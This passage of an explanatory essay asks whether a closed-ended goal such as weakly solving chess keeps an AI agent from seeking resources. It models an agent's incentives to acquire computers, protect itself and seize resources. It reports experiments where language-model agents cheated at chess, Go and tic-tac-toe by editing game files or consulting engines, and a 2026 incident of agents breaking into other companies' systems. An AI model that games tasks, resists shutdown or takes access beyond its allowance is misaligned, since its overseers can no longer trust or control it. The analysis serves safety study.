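shorter files, including the empty one. The agent could in principle test each of them with a proof checker and keep the shortest that passes.

In practice, this would be hopeless, because the number of files shorter than 2 million TB (1.6 × 10¹⁹ bits) has almost five billion billion digits. An agent might find a way to rule out large groups of files at once, but nobody knows how to do this for chess. The agent could therefore have the shortest proof without being able to show that no shorter one exists.

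Losing chess shows the difference between finding a proof and finding the best one. Watkins finished weakly solving the game in 2016, and others have since shortened many of the wins. They could continue for years without proving that no further improvement is possible, but the game would still be weakly solved.

Calculating pi shares many of the advantages of solving chess. Every digit is exact, other programs can check it, and it doesn't depend on human tastes. Bostrom describes an agent that calculates the decimal places "indefinitely", which is possible because pi is irrational and its decimals never end. Calculating only the first trillion decimals would be a closed-ended goal.

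His paperclip example is an agent that tries to maximize the number of paperclips in its future light cone, the part of the universe it could ever affect. If this region contains only a finite amount of usable matter, there is a limit to how many paperclips the agent could make, but no number below that limit would complete its goal.

### Where the example comes from

Several writers have used examples similar to weakly solving chess to illustrate an achievable goal for an artificial agent, but nobody appears to have published this particular example.

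The idea that chess has a definite answer is old. Shannon wrote about it in 1950, but he was discussing how to program a computer to play, not what an agent would do if its goal were to solve the game. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) drew a hypothetical "chess solver" that combined tricks from quantum and time-travelling computers. The solver was a circuit of about 100 chained units that played perfect chess by searching all possible games for the best next move, and it had no goals of its own.

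Zaheen Ahmad, Nathan Sturtevant and Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta asked whether programs that learn by playing against themselves, and then beat strong opponents, have solved the game or come close to doing so. They proposed measuring such programs against weak and strong solutions, and developed their method on small games. They use a solution as a standard for judging how well an agent plays, rather than as the agent's goal.

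In discussions of AI safety, chess is usually a game that an agent tries to win. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote two of the first papers on instrumental goals, used a chess-playing AI as an example, and Crawford's robot has a similar goal. Writers who want an example of a limited goal tend to choose a physical task, such as making Bostrom's 32 paperclips or filling the broomstick's cauldron. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of an AI that can paint all cars pink without filling its future light cone with pink cars.

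The most similar example is a thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine built to settle the hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Like weakly solving chess, settling the hypothesis is a mathematical goal with a definite end point, and the result doesn't depend on human tastes.

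Proving or disproving the Riemann hypothesis may not be an achievable goal. Nobody has shown that mathematicians' usual axioms are enough to do either, so an agent could search forever without succeeding. In chess, by contrast, working backwards through all the legal positions is certain to give the answer.

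## Whether an achievable goal limits what an agent does

An agent whose only goal was to solve chess would have no use for more processors once it had solved the game. This gives some hope that an achievable goal also limits what an agent does to reach it.

However, the agent might need an enormous amount of computing power before it finished, and it might never be certain that it had finished.

These problems matter because of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include staying in operation, keeping the same goals and acquiring resources, all of which would help an agent solve chess. If somebody switched the agent off or changed its goal halfway through the search, the game would probably remain unsolved.

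### Before the game is solved

Stephen Omohundro began *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by asking what harm could come from a robot that plays chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Being switched off would stop it from playing chess, and more computing power would help it play better. But its goal is open-ended, because there is always another game to win.

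Minsky's machine for settling the Riemann hypothesis is closer to the chess agent. Its goal has an end point, but that would limit the machine only after it had taken over the Earth's resources to settle the hypothesis.

A simple formula shows why more computing power helps. Suppose that the search takes T years on the agent's present computers, and that each year there is a probability h that something ends the project for good, such as a war or a decision to shut it down. If the agent multiplies its computing power by k, the search takes T/k years, and the probability of finishing it is

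P = (1 − h)^(T/k).

If a weak solution requires searching about 10²⁶ positions, T is roughly 86,000 years on a million cores. The table below assumes h is 0.1 percent.

| Computing power | Length of the search | Probability of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| A million cores | 86,000 years | about 4 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 100 times as much | 860 years | 42% |
| 1,000 times as much | 86 years | 92% |
| 1,000,000 times as much | one month | 99.991% |

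An agent that scores 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise may not last until the search ends, so it gains from more computing power as long as P is below 1. If h were zero, P would be 1 for every k, and the agent could wait, since the search is certain to end eventually.

By the same formula, cutting h from 0.1 to 0.01 percent raises the probability of finishing the 86-year search from 92 to 99 percent. The agent therefore has a reason to protect itself as well as to acquire computers.

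The gains shrink as P approaches 1, which limits the risks worth taking. Suppose that trying to seize more computers has a probability q of failing and ending the project, perhaps because people notice and shut the agent down. The attempt is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × (P after a successful attempt) > P without it.

With a million cores, the agent has almost nothing to lose and would accept nearly any risk. With a 92 percent chance of finishing, it would accept a risk of at most about 8 percent. At 99.991 percent, it would reject even a one-in-ten-thousand risk of failure. An agent that values every paperclip equally has no such limit, because enough extra paperclips could justify almost any risk.

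A closed-ended goal can therefore make an agent cautious if it expects to succeed anyway, but only about actions that might reduce its chance of success. A free and perfectly safe way to get more computers would still be attractive, however small the benefit.

### After the game is solved

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips instead of as many as possible. He argued that it might keep working after the millionth, because its sensors or memory might be wrong and it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. It could make extra paperclips in case some were missing or, if the number had to be exact, keep counting them.

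A solution of chess could also contain errors that nobody notices for years, as Watkins's proof for losing chess did.

Suppose that the agent has checked its solution once and is 0.999999 certain that it is correct. A second, independent check would find 999 out of every 1,000 remaining errors, and the agent could repair any error it found. The probability that an error escapes both checks is

0.000001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

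so the agent's confidence rises to 0.999999999. If it scores 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, its expected score rises by 0.000000999. That is less than one in a million, but stopping would gain nothing at all, so the agent carries out the check. A third check of the same quality would gain about a thousandth as much, and the agent would carry that out too.

A second check can raise the agent's expected score only if the agent can still correct its solution, though it might satisfy the agent's curiosity either way. The check must also be able to find errors that the first one missed, so running the same faulty program again would hardly help.

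#### Adding a cost

A designer can discourage endless checking by penalizing effort. Suppose the agent loses 10⁻¹² points for every year it uses one core. Searching 10²⁶ positions takes about 86 billion core-years, so the agent loses 0.086 points, which is still worthwhile for a goal that earns 1 point. If a second check repeats only half a percent of the search, the agent loses about 0.0004 points, several hundred times what it would gain from the check, so it stops.

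The penalty has to be in the right range. Above about 10⁻¹¹ points per core-year, solving chess would lose the agent more points than it gained, so the agent would do better not to start. The penalty must also cover everything the designer cares about. If it applied only to the agent's own computers, for example, the agent could save points by breaking into somebody else's.

#### Adding a deadline

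If a deadline makes the agent's score depend only on what it has produced by noon on a certain day, checking the solution that afternoon cannot raise the score. But the agent still has a reason to use every minute before noon, and it may be unsure that its clock is right, as it was unsure of its proof.

A deadline can also increase the resources an agent needs. To finish an 86,000-year search in ten years, the agent would need 8,600 times as much computing power. Without the deadline, it could perhaps have continued slowly, provided that nobody was likely to interrupt it.

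### Is it rational to seek more resources?

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he cares more about the time it would take and because he might fail. Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that resources would help an agent to the claim that the agent is likely to seek them.

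In another example, an advanced AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing new technology or hoarding resources would be irrational because it would only delay the milk. This is a convincing counterexample to the idea that every goal gives an agent a reason to seek more power.

But the example depends on the task being short and on the words "as soon as possible", which discourage delay. Without those words, the agent could spend a year preparing for a perfectly reliable trip to the store. If the task is long, the same words can have the opposite effect.

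Suppose that the chess agent wants to finish as soon as possible and can double its computing power every year, but can't search while it is doing so. If it spends y years on this and then starts the search, the whole project takes

y + 86,000/2^y years.

An agent that starts searching immediately on a million cores would take 86,000 years to solve chess. If it first expands for a whole number of years, the quickest plan is to expand for 16 years, until it has about 66 billion cores, and then search for a little over a year, finishing after about 17 years and 4 months. An agent in a hurry to solve chess may therefore acquire computers first, unlike an agent delivering milk, which would just leave for the store.

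Gallow also asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or offer more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

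These results concern agents whose goals are unknown, while the designer of a chess agent has a particular goal in mind. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out that most of Gallow's paper is about single decisions, whereas they expect dangerous behaviour to involve a series of decisions. Acquiring computers in order to search later is one such series.

Gallow warns against assuming that a very intelligent agent would see little downside to acquiring resources, because a downside is just something the agent doesn't want. This is a fair warning about an agent whose desires are unknown. But a chess agent that scores 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise would want to avoid only what lowers the probability of a solution. It would therefore see little downside to acquiring resources unless seeking them put the project at risk.

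#### Extreme and moderate resources

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin approaches the question through what it means to "promote" a goal. On the probability-based account that Sharadin considers best, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. For example, carrying an umbrella rather than nothing promotes staying dry if it makes staying dry more likely.

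Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. Sharadin doesn't find this worrying, because an agent will rarely have only those two options. It would be more worrying if extreme resources promoted almost any goal better than moderate ones, but he thinks this is false. For example, somebody who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

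In the table above, an agent with a million cores had almost no chance of solving chess, while an agent with a thousand times as many had a 92 percent chance. An extreme amount of computing power therefore helps with this goal much more than an amount that most people would already consider large. The agent's position only starts to resemble that of the person with a dollar who wants a stick of gum once the agent can finish within a month.

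Even then the probabilities are not quite equal, and on a strict reading even a tiny increase counts as promotion. Sharadin thinks such dangerous reasons are probably very weak, so stronger reasons would outweigh them. That seems plausible for an agent that cares about several things, but an agent that cares only about its chance of solving chess has no other goal that could outweigh a weak reason.

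Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that an agent with a better, more direct method can still use others. Drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they also do less important things for their health. Similarly, a capable agent could search for a solution and gather resources at the same time. They also argue that an AI far superior to people might be able to disempower humanity easily, and so with few resources.

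### A theorem about power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the idea of instrumental convergence. He describes a position by the lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position gives an agent more power than another position does if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

Tarsney then considers an agent that maximizes its expected utility and whose preferences are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful of two positions. Every lottery available in the less powerful position is also available in the more powerful one, and some possible preferences make one of the extra lotteries strictly better.

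A stronger result applies when every lottery available in the weaker position lies strictly inside the set of lotteries available in the more powerful one. The agent can then improve on any lottery from the weaker position by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. So any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the more powerful position.

The stronger result doesn't apply if the agent can already solve chess with certainty. The lottery that guarantees a solution is on the edge of the set of possible lotteries, because no probability can be higher than 1. No larger set can extend beyond it in every direction, and an agent that cares only about chess gains nothing from extra options. This is the mathematical form of the hopeful argument, but it requires absolute certainty, since even a 0.999999 probability of solving chess could be improved.

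The theorem's main limitation is that many positions can't be ranked by power. For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

| What the agent values | Best expected utility in A | Best expected utility in B |
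|---|---|---|
| Only one of the outcomes is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Only one of the outcomes is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 4/5 |

An agent with a single favourite outcome prefers B, and an agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers A. Nobody can predict which position an agent will choose without some information about its preferences. Tarsney notes that real choices usually involve such trade-offs, so his theorem may have limited use for predicting behaviour.

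He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, because being able to bring about nearly any outcome would be attractive whatever the agent wanted. It predicts less in a world with many powerful competitors, where seeking power is risky. The chess agent's chance of success also matters. If it already expected to succeed, a small risk would deter it from seeking power.

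The theorem doesn't show that real AI systems have random goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim that they do. He also leaves open how to treat an agent that intrinsically dislikes seeking power. Designers could try to build such an agent, but its restraint would come from that dislike, not from having a goal it can finish.

### One unsatisfied preference among many

An agent trained to solve chess might also care about other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book, that one preference without a limit is enough to make an agent insatiable. A diver who runs out of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile more. They may still want to improve the world without limit, in which case their preferences as a whole are insatiable.

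Suppose that the agent's utility is

U = S + 0.000001 × R,

where S is 1 if the agent has solved chess and 0 otherwise, and R is the number of paperclips it has made. Once chess is solved, S can't increase any further, and only R can raise the agent's utility. From then on the agent behaves like an ordinary paperclip maximizer. Making the weight a thousand times smaller would not change this, although it would affect how many paperclips the agent would give up to solve chess in the first place.

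This is a problem only if the agent has such a preference, and the argument doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a preference becomes more likely as an AI has more goals and they become more complicated. They also consider a superintelligence that only wants a particular car to be red. It could still use energy to make sure that the car was red and to build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

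Whether an agent defends what it has achieved depends on exactly what it wants. An agent that wants a car to stay red has something to protect, because the car could later be painted blue. A chess agent that only wants to have solved the game has no reason to guard the proof afterwards, because nobody can undo its success. If it wants a correct solution to exist in a thousand years, it might protect the storage until then. A designer can avoid this problem by wording the goal carefully, provided that the agent adopts the goal as intended.

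A limited goal may still require a lot of resources. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI satisfied with the resources of one solar system could do great harm if that solar system were ours. It might also treat people as a threat, since they could build a rival AI.

It is less certain that an AI would maximize any utility function. It might instead follow habits that had worked well in training. It could then stop after one check because its training had rewarded stopping. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that planning is useful for so many tasks that a generally capable agent would probably do it, and would then recognise the benefits of power. Habits could also lead an agent to seek power if similar behaviour had succeeded in training. On this view, what the agent does after solving chess depends on its training as well as on whether its goal has an end point.

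### Programs that can only search

A program that can only search chess positions can't seek resources. Stockfish, for example, takes a position and outputs a move and an evaluation. Even if it ran a thousand times faster, it couldn't rent a computer or persuade anyone to leave it running.

Researchers used programs of this kind to solve checkers, Othello and losing chess. The programs examined positions, while the researchers decided how many computers to use and when the work was finished. Each project had a definite end, but that is not why it was safe, since the same programs could have played games forever without threatening anybody.

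The worry is about general agents, which can choose among many kinds of action. Tarsney describes how developers already build them out of language models. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and other software carries it out and reports the results. Told to solve chess, such an agent could write a search program, but it could also look for cheaper computers or ask people for money. Somebody who only wants the solution could avoid these risks by using a narrow program. But solving chess probably requires new ideas, which would make a general agent more tempting.

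### Language models told to win a game

Experiments with language models provide some evidence about how general agents handle tasks with an end point. In 2025, researchers told models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models altered the game instead of trying to find better moves.

*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes a similar experiment with tic-tac-toe, in which the opponent used a module for perfect play, so a model could not beat it fairly. Models most often cheated by editing the file that stored the board. They removed the opponent's pieces, gave themselves an extra turn, or set up a position one move from a win. Less often, they changed the rules for winning or tried to replace the opponent with a weaker program. When told not to lose, they often left the game unfinished.

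Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well by doing something its designers did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. Every model exploited the instructions at a noticeable rate in most of the settings. Reasoning training with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, substantially increased the rate.

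#### CheatBench

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, includes board games that the agent can win honestly. Agents started in favourable positions from 30 hard chess puzzles and 20 games of Go. They played against the engines Stockfish and KataGo, which the instructions described as another model's agent. Each agent had an hour and could restart the game up to six times.

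The instructions presented the game as a tournament to evaluate the agent's own playing ability, but did not explicitly forbid help from an engine. They also encouraged the agent to look around the files, one of which contained the address of a service that could evaluate positions and rank moves. Cheating included asking this service for help, trying to get help from another engine, and changing the game's files, but not finding the address.

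The following table gives the percentage of attempts in which each agent cheated. The last column comes from a different part of the benchmark, where agents had to prove an open mathematical conjecture and could find an archive that supposedly contained a proof.

| Agent | Chess and Go | Mathematical research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 92% |
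| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 75% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 98% |

Winning one game is a closed-ended task, so an end point does not guarantee that an agent will reach it in the intended way. Agents also behaved very differently from one another, so the task alone does not determine what they do. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the board games but opened the archive in most of its attempts at mathematical research.

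How often a model cheats also depends on the software around it. When Phan and colleagues replaced each company's own agent software with a general-purpose alternative, Muse Spark's cheating rate in the board games rose from 50 to 94 percent, while Kimi K3's fell from 31 to 14 percent.

Small changes in the instructions can have a large effect on what an agent does. Phan and colleagues repeated another chess experiment, by Dean Valentine, in which an agent played against Stockfish and could secretly consult an engine. With the original instructions, which said the aim was to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90 percent of its games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30 percent. When one sentence was changed to say the aim was to measure chess ability against "other players", the rates fell to 15 and 0 percent.

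Each figure comes from only 20 games, but Astra's drop from 18 games to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. Phan and colleagues suggest that the original wording left the agent unsure what it was supposed to do because the task was impossible, since no language model can beat the best engines by its own play. The high rates in that version may therefore partly reflect confusion about the rules.

Reminders not to cheat also work better on some agents than on others. In CheatBench's chess games, adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions reduced the cheating rate to zero for Astra and Fable, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87 percent of its games.

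None of these experiments tested whether an agent would keep acquiring resources after reaching its goal, because each attempt ended soon after the game did. Cheating, such as getting the best move from an engine, also took less work than playing honestly, whereas Minsky's machine takes over the Earth because it has no shortcut. The experiments are better evidence that an agent may satisfy the wording of a task without doing what its designer wanted.

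An agent told to weakly solve chess could take similar shortcuts. It might tamper with the program that verifies its proof, or present somebody else's false proof as correct. People could guard against this by running a separate verifier on computers that the agent can't reach.

The real event closest to Minsky's scenario happened outside these experiments, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on an evaluation with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Phan and colleagues report that reward gaming contributed. The agents had tasks to complete, but this did not keep them within the computers provided. The incident doesn't show that they were seeking unlimited resources, or that they would have continued once nothing could improve their results.
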